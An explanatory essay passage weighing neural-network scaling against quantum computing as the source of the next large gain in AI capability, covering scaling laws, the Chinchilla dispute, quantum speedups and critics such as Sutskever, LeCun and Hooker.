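# Scaling neural networks or quantum computing: where the next large gain in AI capability could come from

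## The question, and the background it needs

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) estimate what computer systems will be able to do, and by when. Many extend a measured trend. This works badly for advances that researchers have demonstrated in theory or in a laboratory but nobody yet uses at scale, because these advances don't affect the trend until someone puts them to use.

Neural networks, the technique behind current AI, date from the middle of the twentieth century. Their commonly cited turning point came decades later, when researchers began running them on graphics processors (GPUs), chips first built for drawing images (Gundlach, Kukina and colleagues, 2025, *Quantum Deep Learning Still Needs a Quantum Leap*). Quantum computing has had no such turning point so far. In 1994 Peter Shor discovered how a quantum computer could factor large whole numbers and so break much of the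 encryption in use, and in 2001 a team used a very small quantum computer to factor 15. The computer scientist Ronald de Wolf (2019), in *Quantum Computing*, lecture notes he last updated in August 2026, puts the most advanced machines at 100 to 200 qubits, far too few to factor the numbers that protect real messages.

The question is which half-finished advances could produce the next large gain in AI capability, and when. Capability means the range and difficulty of the tasks a system completes reliably. The two main candidates are scaling, which means giving existing kinds of neural network far more computation, and moving some of the work to quantum computers.

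### Where gains come from

AI progress comes from more computation, better methods, and more or better data. Developers count training computation in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. A better method reaches the same performance with fewer FLOP, which forecasters call algorithmic progress. Halving the FLOP needed for some level of performance has the same effect, at that level, as doubling the available computation, so it is hard for outsiders to tell whether a gain came from better methods or more computation. Data means the text, images or records of past attempts that a system learns from.

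Scaling makes a neural network larger without changing its basic design. It takes more data as well as more computation, because a larger network normally needs more text to learn from. Supporters of scaling rely on scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that predict a network's error from its size, data or computation.

Quantum computing is harder to place. It involves a new machine, but one that performs each operation much more slowly than an ordinary ("classical") computer. Any gain therefore has to come from algorithms that only the quantum machine can run, which makes it partly a matter of method. Quantum computing could also contribute through data. In *The Virtuous Cycle of Quantum-Classical Machine Learning*, Tomašev, McClean and Bausch (2026) describe "quantum data", meaning physical states that a quantum computer takes in before anyone has measured them. For some tasks on such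 data, theorists have proved exponential advantages that no amount of classical computation can overcome, though Tomašev and his co-authors acknowledge that many of the proofs concern artificial constructions.

### Neural networks and transformers

A neural network is a large formula that turns one list of numbers into another. It consists of small units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, and applies a simple fixed rule to the sum, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. With that rule, a unit with inputs 2 and 3 and weights 0.5 and −1 gets a sum of −2 and outputs 0. If the second weight were 0.1, it would output 1.3. The weights, with a few other adjustable numbers, are the network's parameters. Two networks of the same shape can differ only in their parameters, and that difference can make one useful and the other useless.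 DeepSeek V3, a Chinese language model released in December 2024, has about 685 billion parameters by Gundlach and colleagues' count.

These values are set by training. A program starts with random parameters, feeds in an example, and measures the error, which is how far the output is from the desired one. It then uses calculus to work out whether slightly increasing each parameter would raise or lower the error, shifts all of them a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeats the process with more examples. For a language model, the example is a passage of text and the desired output is the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. Datasets now contain about 10¹³ tokens. This first stage is called pretraining, and developers now follow it with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the program rewards successful attempts at a task. Inference is the use of the network after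 training, with the parameters fixed. It also uses computation, and a good deal more of it when a model writes out long reasoning before its answer.

Current large language models are based on the transformer, a network design introduced in 2017. A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers, then alternates two operations many times. The first, attention, computes a relevance score for pairs of tokens and updates each token's list with a weighted mixture of information from the others. In the sentence "the pump failed because its valve had rusted", attention can carry information about the pump to the token "its". The second passes each token's list separately through ordinary layers of units. After the last layer, the network outputs a probability for every possible next token.

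Attention over N tokens involves a table of N² scores, which is a million scores for 1,000 tokens and ten billion for 100,000. Most of the arithmetic, in attention and in the rest of the network, is matrix multiplication, which means multiplying large tables of numbers. GPUs do enormous amounts of it in parallel. A quantum computer that took over this work would be competing with classical chips at the kind of computation they do best.

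### Qubits, and what a measurement returns

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. The state of a qubit, its quantum counterpart, consists of two numbers called amplitudes, α₀ for the value 0 and α₁ for the value 1. When both are nonzero, the qubit is in a superposition. Amplitudes can be negative or complex (with an imaginary part), and they cannot be measured directly. Measuring the qubit gives 0 with probability |α₀|² and 1 with probability |α₁|², and these probabilities sum to one. Measurement also destroys the superposition, leaving the qubit in the state that matches the result.

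Amplitudes, unlike probabilities, can cancel. De Wolf illustrates this with the Hadamard gate, a basic operation that turns a 0 into a superposition with amplitudes 1/√2 and 1/√2, and a 1 into one with amplitudes 1/√2 and −1/√2. Applying the gate once to a 0 and then measuring gives 0 or 1 with equal probability, like a fair coin toss. If the gate is applied twice before measuring, the two contributions to the amplitude of 1 are +1/2 and −1/2, which sum to zero, while the two contributions to the amplitude of 0 are both +1/2, which sum to one. The measurement then always returns 0, whereas tossing an ordinary coin a second time leaves the result random. This cancelling and reinforcing is called interference, and quantum algorithms depend on it.

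A register of n qubits has 2ⁿ amplitudes, one for each string of n bits. For 40 qubits that is about 1.1 trillion. A quantum circuit can apply a function f once to a superposition of all 2ⁿ inputs, and the resulting state involves every value of f. But measuring that state yields only one random input and its value of f, and the rest is lost. A classical computer could do as well by picking an input at random and computing f. So the common belief that a quantum computer tries all answers at once and reads off the best is wrong. In Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Quantum Computing So Hard to Explain?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls this belief the "fundamental misstep" of popular accounts.

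A theorem that Alexander Holevo proved in 1973 makes the limit exact. If a sender encodes a message in n qubits, no measurement can extract more than n classical bits of information about it, even though the state has 2ⁿ amplitudes. (The limit rises to 2n bits if the sender and receiver already share entangled qubits, whose measurement results are correlated in a way that separate states cannot reproduce.) If the sender encodes 20 random bits in 10 qubits, the receiver has at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of recovering them all correctly. Suppose a quantum computer with 1,000 reliable qubits somehow held a trained network the size of DeepSeek V3 in its amplitudes. At eight bits per parameter, reading out the network would take at least 5.5 billion measurements, each on a freshly prepared state.

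Holevo's bound limits how much information can be read out of a quantum computer, but many hard problems have short answers, so the bound does not rule out fast quantum algorithms. The designer of such an algorithm has to arrange the interference so that contributions to wrong answers cancel and those to the right answer add up, without knowing beforehand which answer is right.

Grover's search algorithm of 1996 does this for an unsorted list. In a list of four items with one marked, each item starts with amplitude 1/2. The algorithm flips the sign of the marked item's amplitude to −1/2, which brings the average of the four to 1/4, and then reflects every amplitude about that average. The three wrong items go to 0 and the marked one goes to 1, so a single query to the list finds it. Longer lists need more rounds, about √N for N items. No quantum algorithm can do much better, because any quantum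 search of an unstructured list needs at least about √N queries. Aaronson (2022) recounts the proof, which dates from 1994, before Grover's algorithm, in *How Much Structure Is Needed for Huge Quantum Speedups?*. This limit also means that a quantum computer doesn't really try everything at once, since that would take only one query.

### Quadratic and exponential speedups

A quantum algorithm offers a speedup when its number of steps grows more slowly with the size of the problem than that of the best known classical algorithm. A quadratic speedup, such as Grover's, reduces the number of steps to roughly its square root. An exponential speedup replaces a number of steps that grows exponentially with the input's length with one that grows only as a fixed power of that length. The table uses a problem that takes 2ⁿ steps classically, with n² steps as the example of an exponential speedup.

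| Input length n, in bits | Classical steps (2ⁿ) | With a quadratic speedup (√2ⁿ) | With an exponential speedup (n²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 32 | 100 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 1,024 | 400 |
| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | about 1 million | 1,600 |
| 80 | about 1.2 × 10²⁴ | about 1.1 trillion | 6,400 |

In the top row, the algorithm with the exponential speedup takes more steps than the one with the quadratic speedup. It takes fewer steps only on larger inputs, and the difference becomes enormous as the input grows.

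Exponential speedups are also rare. The known ones exploit special structure in the problem, such as the hidden periodic pattern that Shor's factoring method uses. Aaronson thinks simulating physics and chemistry is still the best prospect for an economically useful exponential speedup. Quadratic speedups apply far more widely.

### Fewer steps, less time, more capability

Discussions of quantum computing and AI often conflate three claims: that an algorithm needs fewer steps in theory, that a real machine running it finishes sooner, and that an AI system becomes more capable as a result.

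The claim that a quantum algorithm needs fewer steps is mathematical, but it is always a comparison with the best known classical algorithm, so a better classical algorithm can undo it. Several well-known quantum speedups for machine learning shrank after 2018, when researchers found classical algorithms that were nearly as good, a process called dequantization.

Whether a quantum computer finishes sooner also depends on how long each step takes. Choi, Moses and Thompson (2023), in *The Quantum Tortoise and the Classical Hare*, say that a problem has "quantum economic advantage" when a quantum computer exists that can solve it faster than a comparably expensive classical one. The quantum computer must have enough qubits to run the problem, and its algorithm must save enough steps to make up for its slower operations. *Introducing the Quantum Economic Advantage Online Calculator* (2025) finds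 the break-even problem size by setting the classical step count equal to the quantum step count multiplied by the hardware slowdown. For a quadratic speedup, N = S√N, where N is the problem size and S is the slowdown, so the break-even size is S².

Because S is squared, the threshold is very sensitive to it. Choi and colleagues use a slowdown of 10⁶ in their example of searching for a DNA sequence in a long string, and get a threshold of 10¹² letters, about a thousand human genomes. Gundlach and colleagues put the slowdown at 10¹³, which raises the threshold to 10²⁶. They multiply a factor of 10³ for slower operations by 10² for error correction (encoding each reliable qubit in many unreliable ones) and by 10⁸ for the number of operations that a GPU performs in parallel for the same money. A training set of 10¹³ tokens is ten times the lower threshold and far below the higher one. Even the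 lower threshold is optimistic, because it assumes that the data are already in a form the quantum algorithm can use. Reading in N letters takes about N steps, which cancels the gain unless many searches share the same data.

A search at the higher threshold, 10²⁶ items, would also take too long. The quantum computer needs about 10¹³ steps, which at the two million operations a second that Choi and his co-authors assume for existing hardware is 58 days before any allowance for error correction. Gundlach's team allows a machine-learning subroutine a month at most. An algorithm that needed only the fourth root of the classical steps would do much better. With the same slowdown of 10¹³, it would break even near 2 × 10¹⁷ items, and the quantum computer would finish in some 20,000 steps. *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage* (2020), by Babbush, McClean and colleagues,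 uses its own resource estimates and also concludes that quadratic speedups have poor prospects with current error-correcting codes and designs, while quartic (fourth-root) speedups have much better ones. The exact thresholds will change with hardware and prices, but an argument for quantum AI that rests on Grover's algorithm alone is weak.

A faster computation need not make an AI system more capable. In 2019 Google used 53 qubits to run a sampling task that was beyond the classical computers of the day, but de Wolf calls the task "rather useless". When the faster task is part of AI work, the overall speedup depends on how much of the work it makes up. If a quantum computer eliminated the time spent on a component that takes a fifth of a training run, the whole run would finish only 1.25 times as fast, and the benefit to developers would depend on how much capability extra computation still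 brings. Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind and Google Quantum AI and so have reason to be hopeful, report that outsiders commonly take an exponential speedup in linear algebra to imply an advantage in machine learning, and that such advantages often shrink once all the resources needed for a real problem are counted.

### Four views

People who think scaling is enough expect the next large gain to come from training and running existing kinds of neural networks with far more computation. Others think these networks lack something that no amount of computation will supply, so new learning methods must come first. Advocates of quantum computing argue that some calculations useful to AI, and some kinds of data, will stay out of reach of classical computers of any size. A fourth group expects other unconventional chips, such as those that compute with light or imitate the brain's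 circuitry, to matter sooner than quantum computers because they are closer to practical use.

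## The view that scaling existing networks is enough

Supporters of scaling accept that engineering keeps improving, but they see no need to wait for a new kind of network or a new kind of computer. Their argument is short:

1. A network's prediction error falls by a predictable amount as its training computation grows.
2. A network that predicts better also gains broader abilities, including some that nobody trained it for.
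3. Developers can buy the extra computation.
4. Large gains in capability therefore need no new design.

The sceptical essay *larger language models may disappoint you* reconstructs "the enthusiast's argument", which starts from the same premise, "Loss scaling will continue." Loss is the error that training reduces.

### Where the argument comes from

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist best known for his work on reinforcement learning, makes the historical case for scaling in *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). He concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods able to exploit more computation have outperformed, by a large margin, methods that build in human knowledge. The program that defeated the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, while most computer-chess researchers had been trying to encode how people understand the game. About 20 years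 later, programs that combined search with learning from self-play had similar success in Go. In speech recognition, statistical models beat systems that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. In vision, networks that learn from images replaced hand-designed edge detectors.

Sutton also explains why researchers keep making the mistake of building in human knowledge. During a single project, the available computation hardly changes, so adding human knowledge is the quickest way to improve results. Over a slightly longer period, computation becomes far cheaper, and the built-in knowledge hinders further progress.

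Sutton picked these cases himself, and his essay doesn't count the fields where expert knowledge won. The cases also don't show that scaling existing networks is enough, because self-play, deep networks and hidden Markov models (the statistical method that won in speech recognition) were all new to the fields where they succeeded. The bitter lesson is therefore a good reason to prefer methods that can use more computation, including the transformer, but it gives no reason to think that the transformer is the best of these methods or that no new ones will follow.

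In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern (2020) applies the idea to neural networks. The essay responds to GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI announced in May 2020. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as its predecessor GPT-2, and a design that Gwern considered already obsolete. Yet it could pick up a new task, such as unscrambling anagrams, from a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its parameters, though nobody had built in this ability to learn from examples. Gwern hypothesizes that intelligence needs only simple units and simple learning rules, given enough varied experience and computation, and that many supposed defects of neural networks disappear as the networks get bigger.

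Gwern also argued in 2020 that there was enough money to keep scaling. GPT-3 had cost perhaps $5 million to train, which was trivial compared with the cost of government science projects, and he thought networks with trillions of parameters would cost $10 million to $100 million. But scaling also requires chips, electricity and text, which money alone doesn't supply.

Some leaders of AI laboratories hold a strong form of the hypothesis. A 2026 survey note with almost the same title as Gwern's essay, *The scaling hypothesis*, attributes it to Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic. As the note describes their view, continued scaling with suitable further training will lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), and the constraints are computation, data and engineering. Both men have led companies that bet heavily on scaling, so their confidence isn't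 independent evidence. The note attributes a weaker form to most practitioners. In this form, scaling will keep improving capability, but AGI will need changes to the design or training objective. The weaker form is enough to support the claim that scaling could bring the next large gain.

### The first pretraining laws

Amodei also guided the OpenAI project that produced the first influential scaling laws for language models, described in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). The team trained transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. It recorded each network's loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the actual next token, averaged over many tokens. The loss would be zero if a network always gave the right token a probability of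 1, and about 2.3 if it always gave it a probability of 1/10.

The loss followed power laws, so multiplying an input by a given factor always multiplied the loss by the same amount. Doubling the number of parameters, with plenty of data, multiplied the loss by 0.95. Doubling the data, with a large enough network, multiplied it by about 0.94. Doubling the computation, used in the best way, multiplied it by about 0.97. These trends held over six orders of magnitude or more without visibly bending, though Kaplan and his co-authors pointed out that they must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

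With small factors like these, progress is dependable but takes large increases in resources. Under the scaling law for computation, cutting the loss by 10 percent takes about eight times as much computation. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still says that each doubling of model size or data lowers the loss by only a few percent.

To relate the three quantities, Kaplan and colleagues counted operations. When a network processes a token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so the forward calculation costs 2 FLOP per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters costs about twice as much again. That makes 6 FLOP per parameter per token, and the cost of training is

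C ≈ 6ND

where C is the total computation in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The formula leaves out the attention scores, which are a small part of the cost when the passages are short relative to the width of the network.

### The disagreement over the best size

With a fixed computation budget C, developers must train a larger network on fewer tokens. Kaplan and colleagues found that developers should put most of any increase in computation into network size, with N growing as C^0.73 and D as C^0.27. With ten times the computation, they would train a network more than five times as large on less than twice the data. Developers followed this advice, training GPT-3 and DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher on about 300 billion tokens each.

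Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind reached a different answer in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 networks, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best split of computation between network size and data in three ways. First, they trained networks of fixed sizes for different lengths of time and noted which had the lowest loss at each level of computation. Second, they fixed nine levels of computation, trained networks of various sizes at each, and found the bottom of the resulting U-shaped loss curve. Third, they fitted one formula to all the final losses. The three methods gave exponents for N of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, so size and data should grow at about the same rate, each roughly tripling when computation increases tenfold.

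They tested this by training a new model, Chinchilla, with the same amount of compute as Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters, a quarter as many as Gopher, but was trained on more data, 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat Gopher on almost every evaluation.

The learning-rate schedule turned out to explain little of the disagreement, though DeepMind's team had considered it the main cause. The learning rate is the size of the adjustment at each training step, and developers usually lower it gradually during a run. Kaplan's team had used one long schedule for runs of every length, so its shorter runs ended before the rate had come down. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) recreated the OpenAI setup and corrected it one step at a time. On one dataset the exponent for N began at 0.84. Counting the work of the network's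 last layer, which Kaplan's team had left out, lowered it to 0.71. Shortening the warm-up period at the start of training, which was too long for small networks, lowered it to 0.60. Matching the learning-rate schedule to each run lowered it only to 0.57. When they instead tuned the batch size, learning rate and one other optimizer setting to each network's size, it fell to 0.50, even though the learning rate in those runs never decayed.

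Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute most of the difference between the two laws to how parameters were counted. Kaplan's team had left out the embeddings, the tables that convert tokens into lists of numbers. Embeddings are a negligible share of the parameters in a large network, but they can be half the total in a network with ten million other parameters. When Pearce and Song applied the same exclusion to the Chinchilla formula at the sizes Kaplan's team had used, they got exponents of 0.74 to 0.78.

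Both reconciliations are based on small networks, and the largest that Porian's team trained had 901 million parameters. The main controlled evidence at large scale is the comparison between Chinchilla and Gopher. Still, the dispute shows why extrapolation is risky. Kaplan's curves looked clean over many orders of magnitude, but the advice developers drew from them was wrong because of details that mattered only at small scale.

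### The loss formula, with numbers

The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted is

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. A/N^a is the loss added by having only N parameters, and B/D^b is the loss added by training on only D tokens. A and B set how large these added losses are, and the exponents a and b set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

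For Chinchilla, N is 7 × 10¹⁰ and D is 1.4 × 10¹². Raising N to the power 0.34 gives about 4,868, and 406.4 divided by that is 0.0835. Raising D to the power 0.28 gives about 2,517, and 410.7 divided by that is 0.1632. Adding these two results to E gives a loss of 1.937. Training takes 6 × 7 × 10¹⁰ × 1.4 × 10¹², or 5.88 × 10²³ FLOP.

Making both N and D ten times larger takes 100 times the computation. The size penalty shrinks by a factor of 10^0.34, about 2.19, to 0.0382, and the data penalty shrinks by a factor of 10^0.28, about 1.91, to 0.0856. The total loss falls by only 6 percent, to 1.814, but the part above E halves, from 0.247 to 0.124. Halving that part again would take about another hundredfold increase in computation.

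The published constants were slightly wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), a replication from the research organisation Epoch AI, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours in one of DeepMind's charts and repeated the fit. DeepMind had rounded b from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflated the data penalty by about 13 percent at typical dataset sizes. Its fitting program had also stopped before it found the best values, as the original team confirmed. The corrected constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658.

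| | Published constants: Chinchilla | Published constants: ten times N and D | Refit: Chinchilla | Refit: ten times N and D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6900 | 1.6900 | 1.8172 | 1.8172 |
| Size penalty | 0.0835 | 0.0382 | 0.0815 | 0.0366 |
| Data penalty | 0.1632 | 0.0856 | 0.0752 | 0.0324 |
| Loss | 1.9367 | 1.8138 | 1.9739 | 1.8862 |

The two versions give losses for Chinchilla that are within 2 percent of each other, but they differ in how much further the loss can fall. With the published constants, the larger model's predicted loss is 1.814, which is lower than the refit allows for any model.

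The correction also removed an inconsistency. At the best split of a fixed budget, shifting a little computation from size to data should not change the predicted loss, which means that a × (size penalty) = b × (data penalty). With the published constants, the two sides are 0.028 and 0.046 for Chinchilla, so DeepMind's formula implied that the model should have been smaller and trained on more data. Besiroglu and colleagues put the implied ratio at about 70 tokens per parameter, but Chinchilla used 20. With the refitted constants, the two sides are 0.028 and 0.027, and the best ratio is about 20, in line with DeepMind's other two methods.

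### How the formula stands now

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) examined how far various perturbations change the original analysis, and confirmed its advice to grow model size and data together. The constants are less certain. In the refit, B is 2,085 with a standard error of 1,293. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026), which is about the difficulty of estimating scaling laws, still treats the five-constant Chinchilla fit as the widely used approach.

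The form of the equation is also open to challenge. The formula in *Skaling* (2026) combines features of the Kaplan and Chinchilla formulas. On one collection of training runs, its error in extrapolating to larger networks was about a third of the Chinchilla formula's. But on the same runs, the two formulas were about equally accurate at the farthest extrapolation, which is the kind forecasters most need.

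Developers have stopped following the 20-to-1 ratio. Meta reportedly trained its 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 15 trillion tokens, over ten times the Chinchilla amount, according to *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024). This is consistent with the law, because Chinchilla's ratio gives the lowest loss for a given amount of training computation and ignores the computation needed to use the model afterwards, which is lower for a small network. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) gives the example of a developer who wants the quality of a Chinchilla-style model with 30 billion parameters and expects it to process 10¹³ tokens in use. Training a 13.6-billion-parameter model on 2.84 times the data would cut the total computation by 28 percent.

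The claim that error falls predictably is well supported for pretraining, within the range of the experiments. It covers less of current practice than it did in 2022, because developers now also scale reinforcement learning and inference computation. According to the 2026 survey note, researchers are still working out the scaling laws for inference.

### From lower loss to greater ability

Lower loss matters to users only if it brings useful abilities, so the scaling view depends on showing that it does. The evidence for this is of a different kind from the evidence that scaling lowers loss.

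Gwern suggests how a network trained to predict text could learn general skills. Text from the internet contains a great deal of arithmetic, and early in training the easiest way to predict it is to memorise some common sums. But no network can memorise every sum, and as the examples pile up, a part of the network that does the addition will predict better and take up less room than a growing list of answers. Gwern extends the argument to learning itself, suggesting that a network that sees enough slightly different tasks does best by acquiring a general way to learn new ones. This is plausible and fits what GPT-3 could do, but the essay offers it as a conjecture.

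Better evidence comes from Chinchilla and Gopher, because the two had nearly the same design, data sources and training computation. For Gopher, the loss formula gives 1.99 with the published constants and 2.00 with the refit, so Chinchilla's predicted loss is 1 to 3 percent lower. Despite this very small difference, Chinchilla's test scores were substantially higher. Hoffmann and colleagues report that it scored 67.6 percent to Gopher's 60.0 on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and 65.1 percent to 54.4 on BIG-bench, a collection of varied tasks. Some of the gain could come from test questions in Chinchilla's larger training set. The team acknowledged this risk but thought these two tests were less exposed to it than others.

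Loss is an average per token, and small differences per token compound over a long answer. Suppose an answer is 50 tokens long, every token must be right, and errors occur independently. A network that gets each token right with probability 0.90 will produce the whole answer correctly 0.5 percent of the time. At 0.95 it succeeds 8 percent of the time, and at 0.99, 61 percent. Going from 0.90 to 0.99 lowers the loss on those tokens by about 0.095, close to the reduction from a hundredfold increase in computation in the worked example. The comparison is loose because the loss formula averages over all text, and the tokens that determine success on a task may improve faster or slower than the average.

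This arithmetic underlies a dispute over "emergent" abilities. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues applied the term to abilities, such as multi-step reasoning, that are absent in smaller models, present in larger ones, and impossible to predict by extending the smaller models' results. If they were right, smooth loss curves could hide sudden jumps, and another tenfold increase in computation might produce abilities nobody expected. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that many of the jumps resulted from how the tests were scored. A test that gives credit only for a perfect answer will show a sudden rise even when the probability of each correct token climbs steadily. The 2026 note *The scaling hypothesis* reports that when the three researchers rescored models with partial credit, the jumps became gradual improvements.

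Their result supports the scaling view, which predicts gradual improvement, but it doesn't remove the practical problem. A user who needs a working program or a valid proof gets little from a partly correct answer, so the sudden rise on the strict test is real for that user. Predicting when that rise will come requires a separate estimate for each task. Gwern raised this difficulty in 2020, asking how anyone could tell which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

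The Chinchilla results show how loosely loss is linked to exam scores. The change that raised the model's score on MMLU's international law questions from 77.7 to 90.9 percent left its machine learning score unchanged and lowered its college mathematics score from 37 to 32 percent. Some of this may be noise, since individual subjects have few questions. Before either model's results were known, 73 forecasters had predicted that the best MMLU score would be 63.4 percent in June 2023. Chinchilla passed that in March 2022. The forecasters could have used a scaling law to estimate roughly what loss to expect from a given compute budget, but it would not have predicted exam scores.

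The link may also vary because the laws describe loss on text that resembles the training text. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss on other kinds of text, such as books and Wikipedia, fell by roughly the same amount, which is some evidence that the gains are general. But much of what makes web text hard to predict is names, digressions and odd choices of words. A network can keep lowering its average loss by predicting these better while improving slowly at advanced mathematics, which is rare on the web. Developers can train on more mathematics, but then part of the gain comes from the choice of data.

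### Whether the design can stay the same

The conclusion that no new design is needed has one piece of direct support, which is that shape hardly matters among transformers of equal size. Kaplan and colleagues varied the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 and found only slight effects. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3 percent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. The result doesn't cover designs outside the transformer family or different ways of training.

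Better methods can also bring large gains when the design stays fixed. To match Chinchilla's loss by enlarging Gopher and keeping its 300 billion training tokens, DeepMind would have needed a network of about 2.2 trillion parameters and eight times the computation, according to the refitted formula. According to the published constants, no size would have been enough. Chinchilla reached that loss with Gopher's computing budget because its developers had learned to divide the budget better between network size and training data. Supporters of scaling can fairly reply that this was a discovery about scaling, and that they never expected developers to use computation carelessly. But it means that some of the apparent gain from scale comes from algorithmic progress.

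The constants in the formula describe one family of networks trained in one way, and a better method could change them. Hoffmann and colleagues make this point about the exponents and urge future work to raise them. At present, a hundredfold increase in computation cuts the loss above E to about half its value. If both exponents were 1/2, a rate that theory suggests for some simpler cases, the same increase would cut it to about a third.

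## The view that new learning methods must come first

Critics of scaling mostly accept that larger networks and more data lower the loss. They doubt that scaling will bring the next large gain, because they think people learn in ways that current networks can't.

Ilya Sutskever has moved towards this position, although the 2026 survey note lists him as a believer in the strong scaling hypothesis. In *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and said that another age of research was beginning, "just with big computers". He said companies liked scaling because it was a low-risk investment. But the supply of text is finite, and he doubts that scaling up a hundredfold would transform AI, although it would make some difference. He later clarified that scaling will keep delivering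 improvements but "something important" will still be missing (The Decoder, 2025).

### Learning from few examples, and after training

Sutskever thinks the ability current models lack is generalization, or applying what they have learned to new situations. He compares two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and he thinks current models resemble the first. He also suspects that developers design reinforcement learning tasks with public tests in mind. That would help explain why a model with excellent test scores can introduce a second bug while fixing the first, then bring back the first when the user complains.

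Sutskever accepts the objection that evolution gave people a head start in vision and movement, whereas a network begins with random parameters. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has pointed out that teenagers learn to drive in about ten hours, but Sutskever replies that even a five-year-old recognises cars well enough to drive. People also learn mathematics and programming from far fewer examples than networks need, though both are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. Sutskever concludes that people have a better learning method. This is plausible but not conclusive, since programming may draw on much older abilities, such as planning. He also concedes that neurons may do more computation than researchers assume, in which case part of the human advantage would come from scale.

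He is more specific about one smaller improvement, the value function. In the usual form of reinforcement learning, a network working on a long problem gets no feedback until it finishes. A value function would estimate along the way whether the attempt is going well, much as a chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong. But he thinks a network could learn the same things without one, only more slowly. His company, Safe Superintelligence, has raised $3 billion to pursue his ideas about generalization, but he won't describe them, so outsiders can't assess his solution. He expects it will take 5 to 20 years to build a system that learns as well as a person.

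Another gap is continual learning, or learning after training ends. A new employee learns the job by doing it, but a deployed language model's parameters stay fixed. Sutskever imagines a future system as a very able 15-year-old who goes out and learns to be a programmer or a doctor. In *The sample efficiency black hole*, Patel (2026) doubts that networks have become much better at learning from few examples in recent years, and thinks developers have mostly given them wider and better data. If so, each new occupation may need its own large collection of examples. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection that collecting millions of recorded attempts at every job would take years or decades, and concludes that data shortages would slow progress but not stop it from accelerating.

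### Models of the physical world

LeCun is more categorical than Sutskever. In *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*, published by the French outlet Alliancy in September 2026, he calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He set out his alternative in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). It centres on a world model, a learned component that predicts how a situation will change if the system takes a particular action. The system can then compare actions before choosing one. LeCun wants the world model to learn largely by observation, for example from video, and to predict an abstract summary of what comes next. Predicting every pixel would waste effort on unpredictable details that rarely matter, such as how each leaf on a tree will move.

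A world model of this kind is still a neural network, so LeCun objects to what developers train networks to predict and the data they use. His argument is strongest for robots and other systems that have to act in the physical world. It applies less to the next large gain in general, which could come in mathematics or software, where text and automatic checking supply much of what a system needs.

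### Declining returns to size

Sara Hooker, former head of the research lab at the AI company Cohere, bases her case on existing models. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, a 2024 essay on rules that apply only above a set amount of training computation, she asked whether bigger is always better. In a later essay, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, she argues that the relationship between training computation and performance is uncertain and changing fast, since small models now routinely beat much larger ones. Dubach (2026) summarises her examples in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*: Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon, with 180 billion, and Aya 23, also with 8 billion, outperforms BLOOM, with 176 billion.

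Parameter counts exaggerate these differences. Meta trained the small Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, and Falcon's developers used about 3.5 trillion. By the 6ND formula, training took 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP for Llama and 3.8 × 10²⁴ for Falcon. Llama therefore had less than a twentieth of Falcon's parameters but used about a fifth as much training computation. BLOOM is a weak baseline because its developers trained it on only about two tokens per parameter, a tenth of Chinchilla's ratio.

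A fivefold saving is still large, and it supports Hooker's claim that computation alone is a poor guide to performance. But it doesn't show that size has stopped helping. Meta also used the Llama 3 training method on a 70-billion-parameter network, which outperformed the smaller one. To show declining returns to size, a study would have to keep the method fixed and vary only the size.

### Where past gains came from

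Both sides appeal to history, but forecasters have usually estimated algorithmic progress as the part of the improvement that extra computation doesn't explain. Using this approach, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better methods had cut the computation needed for a given level of language-model performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023.

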